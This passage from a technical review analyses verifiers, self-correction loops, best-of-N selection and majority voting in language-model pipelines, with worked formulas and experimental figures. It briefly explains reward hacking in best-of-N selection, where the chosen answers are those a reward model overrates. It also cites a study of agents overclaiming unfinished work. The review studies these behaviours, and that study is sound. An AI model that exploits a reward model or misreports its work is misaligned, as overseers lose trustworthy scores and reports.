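| Correct answers kept after a false warning | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved on the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the pipeline solved fewer problems because the executor usually kept its original answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied the corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The executor also kept correct answers that the reviewer had wrongly flagged, so making it defer to the reviewer more often would have lost some of those.

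Yang and colleagues tried two ways of making the executor respond to criticism. When they required it to acknowledge each criticism, the share of valid criticism that changed the answer fell to 17.5%. Final accuracy, measured after retries that used feedback from an answer checker, fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could follow the instruction by acknowledging the criticism without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the executor's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%.

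Uptake alone does not explain that second result. Only 22.7% of valid criticism changed the answer in that version, less than in the original pipeline, yet accuracy was slightly higher. The discussion also generated about 1.5 times as many tokens as the pipeline, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, the discussion again incorporated far more of the valid criticism (74% against 9%), but the overall ranking of the designs changed.

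### What happens over several rounds

Li and colleagues measured the effect of repeated rounds with Llama-3.1-8B on nine benchmarks. The model's average accuracy without a check was 64.2%. Besides self-refinement and Self-Train CoT, they tested ProCo, in which the model tests its answer by solving a verification question, and Reflexion, in which it writes down what went wrong before trying again. Reflexion had the unusual advantage of using an answer key to identify wrong answers.

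| Method | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | 53.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| ProCo | 56.6% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Self-Train CoT | 64.2% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| Reflexion with an answer key | 70.5% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 75.5% |

Without the answer key, no method meaningfully improved on the unchecked answers, and after five rounds all three were less accurate. Most of the damage from self-refinement came early, which could happen if each round corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at constant rates. Under constant rates, each change in accuracy is smaller than the one before. Self-Train CoT did not follow this pattern. Its accuracy was unchanged after two rounds, then fell by 0.5 points and then by 2.5, so its rates probably worsened.

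The smaller differences may be due to chance. On GSM8K, Reflexion with GPT-3.5 scored 88.2% after four rounds and 86.2% after five. The loop stops once an answer is correct, so an extra round cannot lower accuracy within a single run. The two figures must therefore come from separate runs, and a difference of two points on one benchmark is within the variation between runs. Averages over nine benchmarks should vary less.

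Samanta and colleagues provide a possible reason for worsening rates. They found that over the rounds, models detected wrong answers more often but recognized correct answers far less often.

A model's recognition rate for correct answers can fall in later rounds even if its judgment hasn't worsened. An answer leaves the loop when the model accepts it, so later rounds contain only answers it has rejected and revisions of them. Suppose a model always recognizes 75 of 100 correct answers and never recognizes the other 25. Its recognition rate is 75% in the first round and zero in the second. Each further round still gives the model another chance to replace those 25 correct answers with wrong ones.

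Even so, the share of wrong answers that the whole process corrected was larger than the share of correct answers it made wrong. It may have helped that the loop ended and kept the answer if the model rejected it but could not name a faulty step. The models rejected about 76% of the wrong answers they judged, so failure to detect errors was not the main reason for the low repair rate.

A vote can also hide losses in individual answers. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small open models write eight solutions per problem, revise each one four times and then vote. They counted flips as shares of all answers, which differ from repair and break rates. For example, if a system is 80% accurate and 4% of all answers flip from wrong to right, the repair rate is 20%. If 4% flip from right to wrong, the break rate is 5%.

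For some models and rounds, the corrections introduced more wrong answers than they fixed. The vote limited the effect on final answers because the new wrong answers rarely agreed with one another. In one geometry problem, a solution had the correct angle of 28° after the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth. Five of the other seven solutions still gave 28°, so the final answer was correct.

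The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, where a plain vote among eight answers got 29.4% right and a vote among eight revised answers got 58.0%. Criticism contributed little of this gain, since the model still reached 55.6% when it rewrote its solutions without criticizing them first. Revising also used far more computation, and Bilal and colleagues did not give the plain vote the same amount.

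Accuracy did not rise steadily with extra rounds. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% on a set of 40 competition mathematics problems after two, three, four and five rounds. The best and worst scores differ by only four problems, too few to identify the best number of rounds.

### Rechecking within a model's reasoning

Models that reason at length also check their own work before any separate verifier sees the answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, using four open reasoning models on competition mathematics. They used GPT-5 to label each step and separated rechecks of earlier results from changes of approach.

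Between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of a solution, and in Qwen3-8B about 40 to 58% of these steps were rechecks. Reflection did not increase with difficulty, as all four models reflected most on MATH-500, which is easier than the other competition sets.

A recheck that confirms a correct result uses tokens but leaves the answer correct. Long and colleagues tested whether models could do without rechecks by detecting the start of each one and inserting an instruction to move on. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for the three models in this test.

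| Model | Normal reasoning | All rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing all rechecks shortened the reasoning by 11 to 13% and lowered accuracy in all three models. A single recheck rarely corrects an error, but a long solution contains many rechecks. If one in ten corrects an error, a solution with ten rechecks contains one correction on average.

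Before each recheck, the selective version looked up the 30 most similar rechecks from earlier solutions. It skipped the new recheck if more than 80% of the earlier ones had only confirmed a result. This shortened the reasoning by 8 to 9% and changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The saving is modest compared with the share of rechecks that change nothing, because the system cannot identify those rechecks in advance.

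### Conditions under which revision works

If a checker never rejects correct answers, revision can't break them, so the break rate is zero, the break-even accuracy is 100%, and any repair is a gain. The answer key in Li and colleagues' experiments is such a checker, and a reliable test suite can come close. Tests that check for behaviour the task didn't require would still reject correct programs.

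However, a perfect verdict contains no information about how to correct a wrong answer. With the answer key, Reflexion repaired only 10.5% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on GSM-Hard after five rounds, while regeneration with notes repaired 46.6% in a single attempt.

Those notes gave GPT-3.5 outside help, because a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote them after seeing GPT-3.5's mistakes on training questions and the correct solutions. Accuracy without the answer key fell from 64.0% to 54.6% when the same examples were used for every question instead of notes relevant to each one. It fell to 53.6% when the model edited its old solution instead of writing a new one, which suggests that the faulty reasoning misled it again.

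Knowing where the error is also helps. When Samanta and colleagues used an answer key to select wrong solutions, a restart from before the first error was on average 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one that kept the error. They used the judgments of three Claude models to locate the first error, so some locations may be wrong. Larger models found the first error more reliably, and all the models did better when they had written their reasoning as separate steps. These results qualify Tyen and colleagues' earlier finding that models cannot locate their own errors.

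In work with files and data, the evidence can come from the task's own materials. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each make ten attempts at office tasks, such as reports and spreadsheets, and then check the attempts against the source files. One part of the check settles claims the attempts disagree on, and another looks for errors in claims they share. The model then picks the best attempt and revises it only where the evidence supports a change.

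In their worked example, three attempts report a company's revenue. Two take the figure of 100 million from a draft, and the third takes 120 million from the final accounts, which replace the draft according to the version history. All three give the amount in dollars, but the source file shows that it is in euros. Choosing among the attempts could correct the figure, but it couldn't correct the currency because all three have it wrong.

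Such shared errors were common. On one benchmark, 34% of the values on which all ten Opus attempts agreed were wrong. Across five benchmarks, choosing the best attempt raised the average score over a single attempt by 4.4 points with Flash and 4.1 with Opus. Revision increased these gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points, about 2 points more than selection alone. These averages do not separate repairs from breaks, but repairs outweighed breaks with both models. The gains required ten attempts at every task.

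Training can improve the verdicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only to judge whether their own mathematics solutions were correct. The training batches contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a model could not get a high reward by approving every solution.

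The models also became better at judging another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the largest model's rose from 64.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary training to solve problems left the smallest model at 46.0% but brought the largest to 68.8%, so verification training had little advantage for the largest model. The models trained to verify also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, with shorter reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to verify averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks using 1,152 tokens per answer, while the model trained to solve problems averaged 38.9% using 4,458.

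Chen and colleagues also tested recovery from errors directly. They inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the 7-billion-parameter models continue from there. The model trained to verify reached the correct answer more often than the original model or the one trained to solve problems. This is evidence of a higher repair rate, but the test doesn't measure the break rate, since a model could do well on it and still abandon correct reasoning too readily.

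## Filtering and choosing among candidate answers

A system can also generate several candidate answers to each question and use a verifier to pick one, without revising any of them. Whether extra candidates help depends on how the system picks and what it does when the verifier rejects them all.

### Submitting an accepted candidate

In the simplest scheme, the generator writes N candidates, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted candidate at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Iyengar derived the probability S that such a system submits a correct answer. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Then

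S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The bracketed term on the right is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and a/s is the verifier's precision. Drawing more candidates makes an acceptance more likely but doesn't change the precision, so under this rule more candidates never lower S, but S cannot exceed a/s, the precision ceiling.

Suppose half the candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones (p = 0.5, τ = 0.9, f = 0.3). Then a is 0.45, s is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.75. With one candidate, S is 0.45, below the 0.50 that the generator achieves without a check, because the system withholds the correct answers that the verifier rejects. S rises to 0.63 with two candidates and 0.73 with four.

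A fallback removes the loss at N = 1. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a rule that draws N + 1 candidates, checks N of them, and returns any one of the N + 1 if the verifier accepts none. In the example above, one in eight rejected candidates is correct, so submitting one as a fallback raises S from 0.45 to 0.50 with one candidate and from 0.63 to 0.65 with two. With two candidates, the system also reaches 0.65 if it checks only one and submits the other if the verifier rejects the first, because a verdict on the last candidate cannot change what the system submits. A fallback makes sense only where a wrong answer does no more harm than a missing one.

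The formula holds for one question at a time and assumes that the candidates are independent. A system's accuracy is an average over questions that differ in difficulty. On 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. They did so for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

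### Strict thresholds

When a verifier gives a score, a stricter threshold usually raises precision but rejects more correct answers. The table compares the verifier in the example with a stricter one that accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Half of the generator's answers are correct before filtering.

| Candidates | S with lenient verifier (τ = 0.9, f = 0.3) | S with strict verifier (τ = 0.6, f = 0.05) |
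|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% |
| 8 | 75% | 88% |
| No limit | 75% | 92% |

The strict verifier does worse than the lenient one with one or two candidates but much better with eight. A system that samples until the verifier accepts a candidate needs 1/s candidates on average, where s is the probability of acceptance. This average is 1.7 for the lenient verifier and 3.1 for the strict one.

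Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for coding agents to fix. An agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model resolved 32.5% of the issues when it submitted a single attempt unchecked. It resolved 25.1% when the system submitted only patches that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be correct. With a single attempt, a filter can change this figure only by rejecting correct patches, so the verifier must have rejected about 23% of them. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates a verifier's error rates from a small labelled sample, selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

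The right threshold also depends on the generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, to compare wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, that number fell to 9. A developer who upgrades the generator and keeps the old threshold may therefore accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

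### Flawed tests and the cost of wrong answers

A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, comes with a few tests per exercise, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more. Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, this false-accept rate rose with the generator's accuracy (rank correlation of 0.97). Stronger models' wrong programs are probably closer to correct and fail only on unusual inputs that the original tests omit.

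Iyengar presents this result as a replication of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), but the two studies measured different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Both results can hold because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

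This limits how far resampling can make up for a weak generator. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy, no matter how many attempts it makes.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm a wrong program can do in use. They gave models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families up to 200 attempts per HumanEval exercise and stopped at the first program that passed the original tests. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost between zero and eight points depending on the setting, and an exercise with no accepted program scored zero. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the score did not penalize additional attempts. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best choice was to make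 no attempts.

More attempts can lower this score even though they never lower S. The model solves the easy exercises early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a generator is right in 90% of its attempts on 50 questions and never right on another 50, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt per question, the system submits 45 correct answers and about 3 wrong ones. With up to two attempts, it submits about 49 correct and 5 wrong, and with up to ten, about 50 correct and 20 wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, two attempts give the highest score.

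The models in that experiment are now old, and the best number of attempts varied between them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts. For the Code Llama models it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

### Choosing the highest score

Under best-of-N selection, the system submits the candidate with the highest score. It always submits an answer, so with one candidate it is exactly as accurate as the generator. With many candidates, its accuracy depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct.

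Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this into a formula. Rank all the answers that a generator might give to a question by their score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the chance that an answer at rank u is correct. The accuracy with N candidates is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) shifts toward the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Accuracy V can fall as N grows only if Q, the chance that an answer is correct, decreases somewhere as the score rises. A fall at large N requires a decrease near the top of the ranking.

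Even a small flaw in the reward model can make accuracy fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the system picks the highest-scoring candidate, and answers in the lower half of the ranking are correct 20% of the time, those in the top 1% are correct 40% of the time, and the rest are correct 80% of the time. Accuracy is 50% with one candidate and 77% with seven, but it falls to 61% with 64 and 43% with 256, which is lower than with one. The scores are misleading for only 1% of answers, so a test of the reward model's average performance could easily miss the problem. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation or reward hacking, because the system selects answers that the reward model overrates.

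Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explained how such a flaw can arise. Correct answers usually have the higher average score, which favours them when there are few candidates. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, however, the highest score among many candidates will eventually belong to a wrong one. For scores that follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w (c for correct answers, w for wrong ones), the highest correct and the highest wrong scores draw level at roughly

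n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This number is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, but about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25, which is more candidates than most systems would draw.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The generators included older open models such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B. Scores often varied more among wrong answers than among correct ones, and in some settings accuracy fell as the number of candidate answers grew.

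Gui and colleagues found few such falls. They used four reward models to score 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and GSM8K. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. The one clear failure occurred when a reward model was given the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. In public data on five tasks, with 32 answers per question, falls were rare and all occurred in code generation.

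The two sets of findings are compatible. A wider spread among wrong answers predicts that accuracy will fall at some N, but that N may be well beyond 32 or 256. Averaging over many problems can also hide losses on some of them. Accuracy that rises up to 256 candidates may still fall by 10,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes countering such a fall by lowering the scores of answers that look unlike a typical response, since a reward model is most likely to misjudge those.

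Choosing the answer with the highest score works better than using accept-or-reject verdicts on some tasks and worse on others. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold when there were at least two attempts. On MATH-500, with answers from Llama-3.1-70B, choosing by a score that combined several weak verifiers was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same scoring method was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

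### Overruling a majority vote

When candidates disagree, the number that give each answer is also evidence of which answer is correct. A verifier that rejects the most common answer has to be accurate enough to outweigh that evidence.

Agrawal and colleagues worked out how accurate a verifier must be to justify overriding a majority vote. On their GSM8K development questions, an answer with three of four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. The odds of being correct are therefore about 3.5 to 1 for the majority answer and 0.11 to 1 for the lone one. When the verifier accepts an answer, it multiplies that answer's odds by τ/f, the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This ratio must exceed about 32 before switching to the lone answer improves accuracy. If two answers have two votes each,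 any ratio above 1 is enough.

On GSM8K, τ/f was 1.6 when the generators, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters, checked their own answers, and 47.5 when gpt-oss-120b was the verifier. The table shows the effect on accuracy, along with a result from workflow planning.

| Questions | Verifier | Accuracy of the vote | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
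| GSM8K | gpt-oss-120b | 88.5% | 61 | 2 | +5.0 |
| MATH-500 | gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 59 | 1 | +5.9 |
| JEEBench | gpt-oss-120b | 24.0% | 28 | 1 | +3.5 |
| GSM8K | The generator itself | 88.5% | 18 | 57 | −3.3 |
| MATH-500 | The generator itself | 56.4% | 28 | 50 | −2.3 |
| JEEBench | The generator itself | 24.0% | 33 | 50 | −2.2 |
| Workflow planning | A model given the tool specifications | 69.3% | 90 | 175 | −5.2 |

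Agrawal and colleagues used the same candidates, prompt and decision rule for both verifiers, so the difference comes from the verifier. Half the questions were altered versions, and gpt-oss-120b had helped vet these by solving them, which could have inflated its results. But it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the unaltered questions.

The verifier's prompt was also strict. It told the model to quote the facts that each solution relied on and to check every condition. With this prompt, gpt-oss-120b accepted 87% of correct candidates on GSM8K but only 25% on JEEBench. The majority answer stood whenever the verifier accepted nothing, so this strictness left errors unfixed but didn't replace correct answers with wrong ones. When the same model could reason freely and name its choice, it fixed 264 wrong answers across the three benchmarks, compared with 148 under the strict prompt, and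 made only 6 correct answers wrong.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the workflow result in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B planned responses to disasters by choosing software tools and specifying which outputs feed into which steps. Each model wrote dozens of plans per task, and a vote selected the most common one. Across the sets of plans, the vote selected a wrong plan when a correct one was available on 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks. In one case, a plan with the wrong tool for detecting changes in images received 22 votes and the correct plan received two.

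A verifier then chose among the three most common plans. When the majority was wrong and a correct plan was among the three, it picked a correct one in 90 of 181 cases, compared with 66 expected from random choice. But it also overruled 175 correct majorities, and accuracy fell in eight of the nine sets of plans. Over all nine sets, it changed about 18% of wrong majorities to correct answers and about 15% of correct majorities to wrong ones. At those rates, the verifier improves accuracy only when the majority vote is right less than 54% of the time, and here the vote was right 69% of the time.

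One safeguard is to let the verifier intervene only when the vote is close. Chen and colleagues found that this prevented most of the damage but produced no reliable gain. The best cutoff for a close vote, chosen after seeing the results, added only four correct plans across the nine sets. When they chose the cutoff on some runs and tested it on another, the net result was one fewer correct plan.

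When a majority vote is already very accurate, a verifier has few errors to correct. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B generated eight answers to each question, and another model used the video to choose one. The table shows the change relative to a majority vote for the two strongest verifiers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the vote | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
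|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes | 59% | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| MLVU-Test | 73% | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| TempCompass | 79% | +7.9 | +9.4 |
| VRBench | 91% | −3.3 | −1.6 |

On VRBench, the vote was wrong on about 9 questions in 100, and the candidates included a correct answer for about 6 of those. A verifier that corrected half of those 6 would raise accuracy only if it changed fewer than 3.3% of the 91 correct answers to wrong ones. Both verifiers lowered accuracy there by a statistically significant amount.

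Verification also did not reliably help when the vote left room for improvement. On MLVU-Test, the vote was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, but the changes from verification could be due to chance. On Video-Holmes, weaker verifiers failed to beat the vote, and Phi-3.5-Vision, a small model, finished 7.1 points below it. The strong verifiers' gains on that benchmark are also less certain than they appear, because a verifier sometimes received credit for an answer that was not among the candidates. The largest gain was no longer statistically significant once such answers were excluded and the number of comparisons was corrected for.

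*Selecting or Solving?* also reports that Muse's advantage on TempCompass disappeared when Muse wrote the candidates itself and the vote's accuracy rose to 87.5%. It attributes this to the more accurate vote, but Muse was also checking its own answers, which could explain the change too. On Video-Holmes, Muse's gain fell from 2.8 points to 0.8 when it checked its own candidates, although the vote was about equally accurate both times.

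A verifier may beat the vote because it is better at answering the questions, rather than because it is good at choosing among candidates. To separate these abilities, each verifier in the same experiment also answered without seeing the candidates. On TempCompass, Muse was 1.1 points more accurate on its own than when it chose among Qwen's eight answers, so asking Muse directly would have been more accurate and taken less computation. On VRBench, Muse was 3.7 points more accurate with the candidates than without them, but still less accurate than the vote. Agrawal and colleagues did not run this comparison, so gpt-oss-120b might also have done better by answering their questions itself.

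## Majority votes by repeated samples or several judges

A system can take a majority vote over sampled answers, as in self-consistency, or over several verdicts on one answer. Adding votes makes the result more likely to match the long-run majority, which helps only if that majority is correct.

Suppose each of k votes is positive with probability q, independently of the others, and k is odd. The probability that most of the votes are positive is

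B_k(q) = Σ (k choose j) q^j (1 − q)^(k−j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

As k grows, this probability rises toward 1 if q is above one half and falls toward 0 if q is below one half. With q = 0.6, the majority is positive 60% of the time with one vote, 65% with three and 73% with nine. With q = 0.4, the figures are 40%, 35% and 27%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, tested majority voting on artificial verdicts whose error rate they controlled. A majority of five raised balanced accuracy from 65.8% to 77.4% when 35% of the verdicts were wrong, but lowered it from 35.9% to 23.6% when 65% were wrong. Voting did not improve accuracy when all five verdicts shared the same errors.

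### Voting on sampled answers

A set of questions usually contains some on which q is above one half and some on which it is below. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the generator is right 85% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of the set, and 40% of the time on the hard ones.

| Calls per question | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Overall accuracy |
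|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 67.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Overall accuracy rises at first because the system improves more on easy questions than it declines on hard ones. After five calls, it has little room to improve on the easy questions but keeps getting worse on the hard ones. With 21 calls, the system is no more accurate than with one.

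Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out when this happens. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the chance of a correct answer on an easy question and p₂ the chance on a hard one. Going from k calls to k + 2 changes overall accuracy in proportion to

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]^m − (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]^m, with m = (k + 1)/2.

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. If p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, p₁ is further from one half than p₂, so p₁(1 − p₁) is the smaller product and the gain shrinks faster than the loss. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls, provided that going from one call to three helps in the first place. That requires α to exceed 1 − 1/t, where

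t = 1 + p₂(1 − p₂)(½ − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)(p₁ − ½)].

In the example, 1 − 1/t is 0.35, below the 60% share of easy questions. If fewer than 35% of questions were easy, accuracy would fall from the start. If p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, the loss shrinks faster instead, so accuracy either rises throughout or falls and then recovers. The paper's printed theorem has some of these inequalities reversed, but the recursion in its appendix and its simulations agree with the version given here.

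Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the best number of calls, which is the odd number nearest to

2 log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the example this is 5.2, so five calls are best.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real data with GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. On 500 fact-checking questions from the AVERITEC dataset, the accuracy of the vote rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. It also rose and then fell on high-school physics questions. When they split the questions by difficulty, accuracy rose steadily on the easy ones and fell steadily on the hard ones.

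The AVERITEC questions have four possible answers, so the correct one can win without a majority. With enough samples, the vote returns the most common answer, whatever its share. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost always be wrong. A correct answer with a 30% share can still win if seven wrong answers have 10% each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this last point, but it also repeats the common view that self-consistency becomes steadily more accurate with more samples, which can be true only when the correct answer is the most common one.

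On difficult questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, using two small models that don't reason at length. Compared with a single answer, majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

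Both results can be true because a question counts as harmed even if the loss is tiny. If a model is right on 5% of its attempts and the vote is never right, that question loses 5 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, while a few questions gained 66 or 70. The count of harmed questions therefore mostly reflects how hard the benchmark was for these models, and the average is the better guide to whether voting helped. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside for testing, voting didn't help Qwen, which scored 31.8% with or without it.

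Agreement among the samples was not a reliable way to choose which questions to vote on. Where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna tried accepting an answer when at least six of the first eight samples agreed on it, and drawing the full 64 otherwise. This was as accurate as always drawing 64 and needed about a third fewer samples, but it did not avoid the losses in accuracy.

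Models that reason at length may repeat the same wrong answer more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning concentrated the errors on fewer wrong answers in all ten comparisons across datasets and model sizes. This should make voting less useful, but the evidence for a loss of accuracy was weak (p = 0.10). No method of weighting votes by confidence reliably beat a plain majority in 280 tests covering eight models and five benchmarks.

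For some recent models, voting among a few calls makes almost no difference. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared one call with a vote among three on questions about legal documents. On 30 items, voting among three identical calls changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction for all four models tested. Voting among three calls made under different conditions raised accuracy by up to 1.1 points on the same items. On another 93 items, it lowered accuracy by 1.0 point for one system, Jev, and raised it by 0.4 points for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

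### Asking one judge repeatedly

The same arithmetic applies to a judge that gives several verdicts on one answer. Repeated verdicts make the majority more accurate where the judge is right more often than not, and less accurate where it is usually wrong.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured this on long outputs from AI agents. The judge had to decide whether an output met one requirement, such as reading a file before editing it, and human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. The table shows how six judges' balanced accuracy on coding tasks changed, in points, when a majority vote replaced a single verdict.

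| Judge | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

Five of the six judges improved, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. On research reports, which were much shorter than the coding records, no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

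GPT-OSS-120B got better and then worse. It was usually right on 80.2% of the requirements, where voting soon brought it close to 100%. It was usually wrong on the other 19.8%, where its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. (The last figure is zero by construction, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine verdicts to sort the requirements into the two groups.)

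The mechanism is clear, but the size of the drop is uncertain because Peng and colleagues ran this test on only a fifth of their benchmark. If that sample had the same proportions as the full benchmark, it contained only about 29 unmet requirements across four equally weighted categories. Changing the verdict on one of them would then move the score by roughly 2 points, so two or three changed verdicts could account for the entire drop.

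Repeating a judgment can change the outcome only when the judge gives different verdicts on the same case. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had honestly reported unfinished work. It gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 91.1% of 774 runs, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. A vote of eight could therefore raise accuracy by at most about 2.3 points. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 28 models and found that repeated verdicts from the same model were usually nearly identical, and that taking the majority of three barely reduced errors.

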